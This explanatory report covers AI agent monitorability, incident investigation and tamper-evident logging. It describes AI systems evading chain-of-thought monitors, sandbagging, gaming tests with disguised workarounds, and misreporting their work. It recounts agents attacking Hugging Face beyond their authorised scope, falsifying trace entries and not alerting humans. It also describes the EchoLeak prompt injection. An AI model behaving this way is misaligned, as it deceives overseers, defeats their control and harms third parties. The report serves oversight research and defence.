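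A model might also shape its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They complied less often when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

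OpenAI called this good news but added that it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay that way. Control soon rose. In September, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases where its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 had done so in only 1.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. In AISI's own test, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though control still weakened over long stretches of reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, control in Astra increased during reinforcement learning.

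Astra's reasoning also reveals less than Sol's even when nobody asks it to hide anything. Its monitorability was lower for most lengths of reasoning, and the system card attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length. In coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, Astra often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the rule. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases.

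When a model writes down less of its reasoning, investigators can infer less from what its record omits. Suppose the investigators of the Keller payment initially think a knowing guess and an oversight are equally likely, then find no mention of a guess in the chain of thought. If the model writes down its guesses 90% of the time, the probability of a guess falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If it writes them down only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or about 41%, and the investigators have learned very little. Sparse records therefore also make it harder to clear a model that did nothing wrong.

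OpenAI also tested what Astra does when researchers give it a reason to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage exercises. In most of these experiments, the researchers had told Astra to evade the monitors. In one, however, learning that a monitor would read its reasoning was enough to make Astra write much less of it, and in some runs it wrote none.

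OpenAI has so far found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text. The company gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve while it worked on a coding task, choosing problems that it could not solve without written reasoning. A monitor that could see everything always noticed the secret work. This result fits a distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* between reasoning that a model must write down to solve a hard task and reasoning that it merely tends to write down. The first kind is much safer to rely on as evidence, but the range of tasks that require it is shrinking.

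### The dispute over Astra's design

Fortune (2026) reported on the day of Astra's release that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. The method saves computing power, but safety experts feared that it would make people lose the ability to follow an AI agent's reasoning sooner. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written shortly before the release, collects the main arguments.

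In response to the first reports, Pachocki said that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra cannot carry out very long chains of reasoning between one word and the next. The analysis contains a guess that Astra makes three or four passes through its layers. According to the analysis, a model that runs through 32 layers twice is no deeper than an ordinary model with 64, and may be slightly easier to monitor.

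Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a depth "dial" set low. If OpenAI could turn the dial up with little or no further training, the statement would be reassuring only until competition gave the company a reason to do so. He also worried that the design would make it natural to build much deeper models later, and he asked whether Astra was already above the trend in hidden reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, also fears that OpenAI has started a race towards models with more and more recurrence.

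Published research gives some support to each side. The looped model with the most passes, a small one called Huginn, was trained with up to 32 and could use 64 afterwards, which is the kind of adjustable setting Greenblatt has in mind. But the largest published looped model uses only two, apparently because making the network bigger is often a better use of computing power than adding passes.

Doubling a model's depth may also matter more than it sounds. The same analysis cites experiments in which multiplying a model's layers by 1.3 doubled the difficulty of the problems it could solve without writing. If that held generally, doubling the depth would raise the difficulty about sixfold, since 2 is about 1.3 to the power of 2.6, and 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6. According to the analysis, the figure is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.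 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in the analysis, says experts on the theory of computation told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

AISI's measurement answers one of Greenblatt's questions, showing an almost ninefold rise from one model to the next, from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. The cause is less clear. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to growing intelligence and not to changes in architecture. Pachocki likewise blames better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) and models' growing ability to reason about their own reasoning. The system card gives a "quite confident" judgment that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

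But controlling what the chain of thought says and reasoning without one are separate abilities, and OpenAI's later research did find that architecture affects the second. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November with Pachocki as a co-author, studied both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity, which means that a model predicts text better after pretraining, improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about perplexity and calls for every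 leading laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in its own models.

On this evidence, early warnings overstated the role of recurrent depth in Astra itself, though Greenblatt's question about the dial is still a good one. Someone investigating a payment finds the same empty trace whether the cause is recurrent depth or the model's skill at predicting text. The cause matters a great deal to a regulator, who could fairly easily write and check a limit on the number of passes but could not ban a model from being good at predicting text.

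Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. No one yet knows whether it would work on a model like Astra. OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that the company did not explain how it would define that limit.

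### Watching live and investigating a year later

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) divides oversight into tracking what agents do while they are in use and, after an incident, understanding what happened. Most of the studies above measure tracking during use, and their results do not directly apply to understanding incidents afterward.

A live monitor has to find a few bad runs among many harmless ones, quickly enough to stop them. If it wrongly flags 1% of a million runs, it produces 10,000 false alarms. An investigator starts with a known harm and perhaps a single run, and can spend weeks comparing the reasoning with bank records and emails. An ambiguous phrase that would be useless as an alarm may therefore be important to the investigator.

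Live monitors can also catch plainly harmful actions without the reasoning. In several of OpenAI's evasion tests, a monitor that could see everything caught all or nearly all of the misconduct, even where the reasoning revealed little. Seeing the actions will not always be enough, since recent models get past monitors that see only actions more often than earlier models did, according to 凤凰网科技's report of AISI's December results. But an investigator usually already knows what the agent did. The retailer, for example, knows that the agent paid Martin Keller and wants to know why. OpenAI concedes that it is often impossible to tell an honest mistake from a strategic one from actions alone, so the decline of written reasoning probably harms investigations more than it harms live monitoring.

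Other ways to investigate a model's reasoning can also be lost over time. A provider can examine a model's internal state while it is running, but a year later someone would have to recalculate that state from the saved context and the exact version of the model, if both still exist. Questioning the model later would also require both. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, with the original reasoning still in the context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the questions prompted, and less from the answers given to the user.

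OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and a model that explains an action later is interpreting the record rather than remembering what it did. But the method costs little to run and needs no change to the model. The provider could ask the agent a few standard questions after every payment above 5,000 dollars and store its raw reasoning along with its replies. By the time Maria Keller complained, three weeks after the payment, an unannounced update might already have replaced the version that made it.

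## What an agent's trace should contain, tested on the Hugging Face incident

Stored reasoning is hard to interpret without the other records of a run, so researchers have tried to specify what a complete trace contains.

The idea comes from robotics. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. In a software agent, the context corresponds to the sensor readings and the tool calls correspond to the robot's movements. The chain of thought is the only part of the agent's internal state that most people can read.

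### Three kinds of cause and three kinds of record

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt methods that accident investigators use to study human error. They trace an incident back through three kinds of cause:

- System factors stay the same from one run to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model.
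- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular run, meaning the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out its choice wrongly.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain because the system and the context create the conditions for them. The term is only a category for sorting failures, and using it does not imply that agents think as people do.

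All four cognitive errors are possible in the Keller case. The refund agent may have overlooked something, knowingly guessed, mistaken Martin's record for Maria's, or chosen Maria and then entered Martin's account number.

The framework specifies three kinds of record to tell such causes apart. Activity logs hold all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. System documentation and access covers design documents, change logs, the exact version of the system, and the means to run it again. Tool information describes what each tool could do, what state it was in, and how the agent gained access to it. The table shows which records help test which causes.

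| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's request and outside information | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the software around the model | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning, responses, actions, and details such as times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design documents, change logs and system files | Yes | No | No |
| Exact version and settings, and access to the running system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
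| Tool information | No | Yes | No |

Cognitive errors have the fewest sources of evidence. An investigator can test for them by reading what the agent wrote and did, or by running the same version again. A company that keeps its prompts and design documents but discards the records of the agent's reasoning and actions can therefore explain very little about the mistake, even though it can explain a great deal about the system. The "No" entries are too strict, though, because nobody can say that the agent overlooked Maria without knowing that her record was in its context.

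Investigating system factors requires records made long before the incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and even OpenAI could not easily explain why. It concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Nobody could have tested that explanation without a log of every change.

The framework also separates what an incident report should contain from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report would identify the exact version and the tools, with private details removed from any logs. The company would keep the complete logs, and keep them longer where an agent handles money or uses people's accounts, both of which the furniture retailer's agent does.

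### What EchoLeak leaves undecided

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Security researchers found that a prompt injection hidden in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it, and public notices described what had happened.

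*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses the case to show how much public information can explain. At the system level, Copilot's software let the malicious instructions in and the confidential data out, and outsiders cannot determine why because Microsoft has not published the design. The contextual factor was that an attacker could place text in the user's inbox, though outsiders know little about which wordings would have worked. The model's cognitive error may have been to mistake the hidden instructions for the user's own request, or to obey them despite recognising that they were not.

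These two errors call for different repairs. Microsoft might solve the problem by marking outside text more clearly if the model could not tell the instructions apart, but this would probably achieve little if the model recognised the outside instructions and obeyed them anyway. The model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts are the best evidence of which error occurred. Customers would also need the repair's change log to judge whether Microsoft had removed the cause or only blocked one form of the attack.

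### From a list to working software

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe logging software that developers can attach to an agent without rewriting it. It produces three streams of records:

- Operational records note when each of the agent's functions starts, finishes or fails, and how long it takes.
- Cognitive records hold the prompts, the model's replies, and any reasoning that the replies mark as such.
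- Contextual records cover the agent's contacts with databases, websites and files.

Every record has its own identifier, a precise timestamp, and a code shared by all records from the same run. An investigator could use these to connect a database search to the reasoning that followed it and then to the payment.

Several details of the design would trouble an investigator. The software stores many inputs and results as summaries. For a database search, it keeps the structure of the query and the number of rows returned. In the Keller case, a count of two would be a valuable clue, but it would not show whether the database had merged the accounts. The software also lets the agent continue when logging fails, whereas the European test for automated cars checks that the system cannot be switched on without a working recorder. It can save only the reasoning that the model's provider sends back,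 which for many models is a summary or nothing. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that the software barely slows agents down, but they report no measurements.

Experts from 13 countries contributed to research priorities that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. A companion document lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. This is more than AgentTrace attempts, and it depends on the written reasoning being faithful.

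The principle also makes developers responsible for building the logging, and the companies that deploy agents responsible for protecting the logs and watching them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the combined record coherent. That rule is sensible for planned cooperation, but in July 2026 more than a thousand agents began cooperating unexpectedly. Nobody had been keeping a combined record, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

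### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving that it had succeeded. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a system they all used to install software.

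*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified weakness, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI had not installed such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

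OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Its systems had been storing the agents' plans throughout, but its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

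OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They eventually received about 1,300 traces, all with the raw chain of thought. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries copied from the message board. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files when put back together.

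Nobody at OpenAI had designed the board as a record, but it was partly independent of the traces because most of the faults that damaged them did not affect it. If the investigators could not find the agent that had written a message on the board, they could tell that part of a trace was missing.

### What was missing from the record

The traces gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and used these to estimate the times of the actions in between. To test this method, they removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes,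 but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also overrepresents stretches where an agent saw the time often.

The investigators did good work estimating the times of actions, but better logging would have made it unnecessary. A precise timestamp takes up about 8 bytes, so timing 10,000 actions would add about 80 kilobytes to a trace. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could check their estimates. At least some of the missing times therefore existed, but not in the record that an investigator would normally read.

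Resets also erased evidence. Each agent ran its commands in a container, a sealed-off software environment that sometimes returned to an earlier state. A reset removed the agent's most recent activity from both its trace and its memory, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and wrote that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A log stored outside the container would have preserved it.

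To estimate how much of the board's activity their traces covered, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the traces for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93. For six more they could identify the agent, or a script it had written, but not the action. In some of these cases the trace ended before the message appeared. They concluded that the traces covered a little over 90% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

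The same method had exposed a much larger gap earlier. OpenAI first provided about 285 traces, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators traced a sample of 15 messages about the attack, they found the sender of only 3. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated that those traces contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had touched the board and supplied about 1,200 traces, some of them already in the first set. Without the board, the investigators might well have assumed that the first set covered most of the incident.

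OpenAI also destroyed some evidence while trying to contain the problem. Agents had been leaving messages in the same system in June, and on 4 July they caused so much traffic that it broke down. Two days later OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the earlier message board. The investigators saw only one trace from before that date. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing, but they could not check this. Restoring a compromised system quickly is reasonable, but OpenAI could have preserved the evidence by copying its contents first.

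The copy of the later board dates from 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could have altered or deleted messages. The investigators saw no successful tampering and think it unlikely, but they cannot rule it out. They also found that agents had planted falsified entries in over 7% of the traces. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small-scale tests.

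The largest gap in the evidence was the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigators could read what HPIM had written, but they could not ask it follow-up questions or rerun the exercise to see how often it would cheat. OpenAI had an obvious security reason for restricting a model that had just attacked another company, but because it encrypted the model instead of deleting it, it could presumably still let investigators run it under strict supervision.

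Forlini notes that OpenAI's account of the incident also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a company can rewrite them. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness, but readers cannot check whether other wording encouraged the agents to go further.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a list of what outsiders would need to find the causes of such an incident. According to The Decoder's summary in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

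The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run HPIM, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

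OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, and they paraphrased others. They state that the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

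Even with every trace available, nobody could have read them all, because many ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about six weeks to read a trace of 5 million tokens, or nearly 4 million words, and about 150 years to read 1,300 traces of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

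The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

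The investigators examined the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but acknowledge that they could not rule this out. A model from another developer might also have made errors, but they would have been less likely to match those of the agents under investigation.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some readers objected to calling this investigation independent. OpenAI chose the period, could edit the text, supplied the computing power, and could decline to invite the same people back after the next incident. One critic wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has when it investigates an air accident. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it decides for itself what to publish.

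Wijk and colleagues take a more favourable view. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But they also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing to removals, though they stand by their conclusions.

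That admission supports the critics more than anything they wrote, because investigators who need a company's goodwill to see the next incident have a reason to be gentle about this one. But the investigators showed that the first traces OpenAI gave them covered a minority of the activity, obtained a much better set, and published a long account of their own weaknesses. Their findings about the days they studied deserve considerable trust. The lack of findings on OpenAI's safeguards or on earlier incidents is not evidence that all was well there, because the investigators had agreed not to examine those subjects.

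### What only the stored reasoning could show

Investigators could have reconstructed much of the incident without any chain of thought. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The message board shows how many agents took part, how they divided the work, and when they turned to Hugging Face. It also contains some of their reasons, since agents often explained what they wanted from each other.

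The agents' main motive is much clearer from their reasoning. According to early accounts, they broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the analysts judged that 97 were interested in the scorer. This was the main motive for around 60%, while around 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap. Still, someone with only a list of stolen files would probably have concluded that the agents wanted the answers, and might have recommended guarding the answers better.

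The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, which could not be established in the Keller case because the chain of thought was missing. The actions alone would have been compatible with a huge misunderstanding. But one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise.

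Some decisions lead to no action. One agent recognised that another was uploading malicious files and decided not to get involved. In a log of actions, it would look the same as an agent that had never noticed the attack. In three to six cases, agents considered alerting a human but did not. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Without a record of their reasoning, OpenAI could not have learned that some of its agents might have raised the alarm if they had been given an obvious way to do it.

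The investigators looked for agents manipulating their own chain of thought and found none, which makes these passages more credible. They also found that agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks and very rarely about deceiving people. The scarcity of writing about deception is more reassuring if HPIM normally writes down most of its reasoning, and OpenAI would have to run the model again to find out how much it writes down.

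## Whether a record can be trusted and a failure rerun

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, and they could not run HPIM again. Investigators can face both problems even when an agent's trace contains every field that researchers recommend. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. Replay means rerunning a system from recorded inputs and settings to reproduce or test a failure.

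### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect a later change to an entry. Most such logs use a hash chain. A hash function H turns any input into a short code, called a hash, and always gives the same code for the same input. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself, e(i), and the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. In a toy version small enough to check by hand, H(h, e) is the remainder when 31h + e is divided by 997, and the chain starts from h(0) = 1. The furniture retailer's log of the Keller refund has three entries. An employee later changes the number of approvals from 0 to 1 to hide that nobody approved the payment.

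| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer records found | 2 | 33 | 2 | 33 |
| 2. Approvals given | 0 | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| 3. Dollars paid | 9,000 | 833 | 9,000 | 864 |

If the employee changes only the approval, the stored hash of 26 no longer matches the entry. A more careful employee would also recalculate the last two hashes, which would make the altered log internally consistent. But if the retailer's auditor received 833 on the day of the payment, the new final hash of 864 exposes the change. Detecting a careful alteration therefore depends on this outside copy of the latest hash.

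The toy function is easy to cheat because 997 approvals would give the same hash as none. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it impractical to find a second input with the same hash.

Even with a strong hash function, the outside copy can only show what the log contained when the hash left the company. The chain protects a false entry, such as an approval that never happened, as well as it protects a true one. And if the software skipped the approval step without recording that it had, the chain links the remaining entries with no visible gap.

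### Who should keep the log

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify entries before any hash protects them, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident experimented with doing so. The obvious remedy is to record an agent's actions somewhere it cannot reach. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) did this in an experiment on coding agents under pressure to pass tests. The agents could not alter the log, but some submitted text and code that concealed what they had done. In 22% of reports, the agent described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. An investigator could catch these agents by comparing what they reported with the actions recorded in the outside log.

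Keeping the log away from the agent is not enough, because the company running the agent may also have something to hide. Under the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, every participant in a transaction keeps its own records, and an independent third party may also keep a log. In another proposal, Notarized Agents, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. In the Keller case, the bank would sign a receipt for the payment request, and the retailer could not alter that receipt without the bank's key.

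### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a working prototype that combines a hash chain with public storage of the hashes. It writes one entry for each action, with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic policy checks and their results
- any human approval, including who gave it and what they saw
- the command that actually ran
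- what changed as a result
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of the agent's software
- who delegated the task, if another agent did.

These fields would settle whether anyone approved the Keller payment, but they would not show whether the model knowingly guessed, because the prototype deliberately leaves out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies too much between models to be a stable record, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. The other fields raise privacy concerns too, and the prototype handles these by encrypting each entry separately, so that an operator can unlock three entries for an auditor without revealing the rest. The same method could probably protect a chain of thought.

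The recorder combines each batch of 100 entries into a single 32-byte code and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Each code depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Anyone with an entry and a short mathematical proof can check that the entry was used to make the published code.

Recording an action in the protected log took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the codes for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At these prices, cost is a weak reason not to protect the log of an agent that handles money.

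The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, which no later entry depended on. Combining entries into batches made changes to the final entry detectable too. Only the published codes could expose an operator who showed different versions of the log to different people, since each version was consistent on its own. The full system detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, so the test mainly shows that the code works as designed.

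Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the corresponding structured field returned only the relevant one.

The prototype cannot record an action that bypasses it. An attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite entries that the recorder has not yet published. At one action per second and 100 actions per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of history. If the operator loses the entries themselves, the published codes prove only that a log once existed.

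Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their system with simpler ways of storing hashes outside the company. They accept that a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on an auditor. For most retailers, sending the latest hash to an auditor every few minutes would probably be enough. A blockchain is more useful when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company trusts the other's choice of auditor.

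### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents open-source software that tries to make a run replayable as well as tamper-evident. The software saves the run as a "capsule", a folder containing the model calls, tool calls, human approvals, software versions and instructions for rerunning it. It then signs the capsule, has an outside authority timestamp it and enters it in a log that accepts only additions.

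One of its replay modes feeds the model's saved replies back into the agent's program instead of calling the model again. In ten tests, the program never called a live model. But only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools finished, because the software did not feed back the tools' saved results. A later report by the same developer in the October edition of *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a version that feeds back those results and stops if the program departs from the recording, but it gives no new measurements.

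NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering that its developer tried. It also captured every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But across all kinds of evidence, it captured only about 65% of what the test scenarios should have produced. A capsule can therefore pass every integrity check while missing about a third of the expected evidence.

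Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false capsule, and no later check would detect it. If the retailer's IT department held the key, Maria Keller would still have to trust the retailer. No independent verifier had tried the checking process when the evaluation appeared. The evaluation lists six defects in the software and its test material, one of which invalidated a result that Seyedkazemi Ardebili then withdrew. Disclosing these defects makes the remaining figures more credible, though they still come from a developer testing their own product.

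Like AgentTrace, NovaFabric lets the agent carry on when recording fails, and it drops events if its temporary storage fills up. This is sensible for an agent that summarises documents but not for one that pays refunds.

### When more audits lead to better concealment

A protected log deters misconduct only if somebody checks it, and an agent may respond to checks by hiding what it does. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and, if so, how much effort to put into concealing it. The developer chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalise a violation in training.

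As an invented example, suppose an agent loses 20 points of training reward when an audit finds a violation. An audit always finds an open violation. The agent loses 3 points by concealing a violation, but doing so cuts the chance that an audit finds it to 20%.

If the developer audits 10% of runs, an agent loses 2 points on average for an open violation. It would lose more than that just by concealing the violation, so an agent that gains 4 points from the violation and one that gains 10 both break the rule openly. The audits catch each of them 10% of the time.

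The developer now audits 40% of runs, four times as many as before. An agent loses 8 points on average for an open violation and 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.6 for a concealed one. The agent that would gain 4 points from breaking the rule now obeys it. The agent that would gain 10 still breaks the rule but now hides the violation, so the developer catches it in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of runs, slightly less often than before.

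A larger penalty can solve this if some evidence survives. With a penalty of 400 points, a concealed violation would take an average of 11 points off the agent's score even if the developer audited only 10% of runs, so both agents would obey. But if concealment erases all the evidence, the violation takes off 3 points however often the developer audits and however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance which audit it will face, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

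In the analysis of the Hugging Face incident, the main evidence survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions were not met. The grader was fixed in advance, so the agents had reason to learn about it. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, and they had nothing to lose from that on a task they could not complete honestly. Credit for stopping would have changed this. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a separate model. In that model, a penalty leads agents to work honestly on solvable tasks but to cheat and hide it on unsolvable ones, unless they earn enough credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done.

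Both models assume that agents respond to rewards in a fairly calculating way, and real training is messier. Their implications for log design are still useful because they do not depend on getting the numbers right. Developers should first store the evidence where the agent cannot erase it, since extra audits may achieve little until then.

### What a rerun needs

Even a complete and genuine log describes only one run. Investigators often want to know whether the failure would happen again, or whether a particular change would have prevented it. To find out, they need to recreate both what the model received and how the computers processed it. Several things have to survive:

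- The weights of the exact version of the model.
- The settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the limit on how long the model may reason.
- The prompts and the rest of the context, including anything the system had remembered about the user.
- The results that each tool returned. Without them, investigators would have to connect the agent to live tools, and it might send Martin Keller another 9,000 dollars.
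- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random choices.
- The versions of all the software, including the code that runs the model, and preferably the type of chip.

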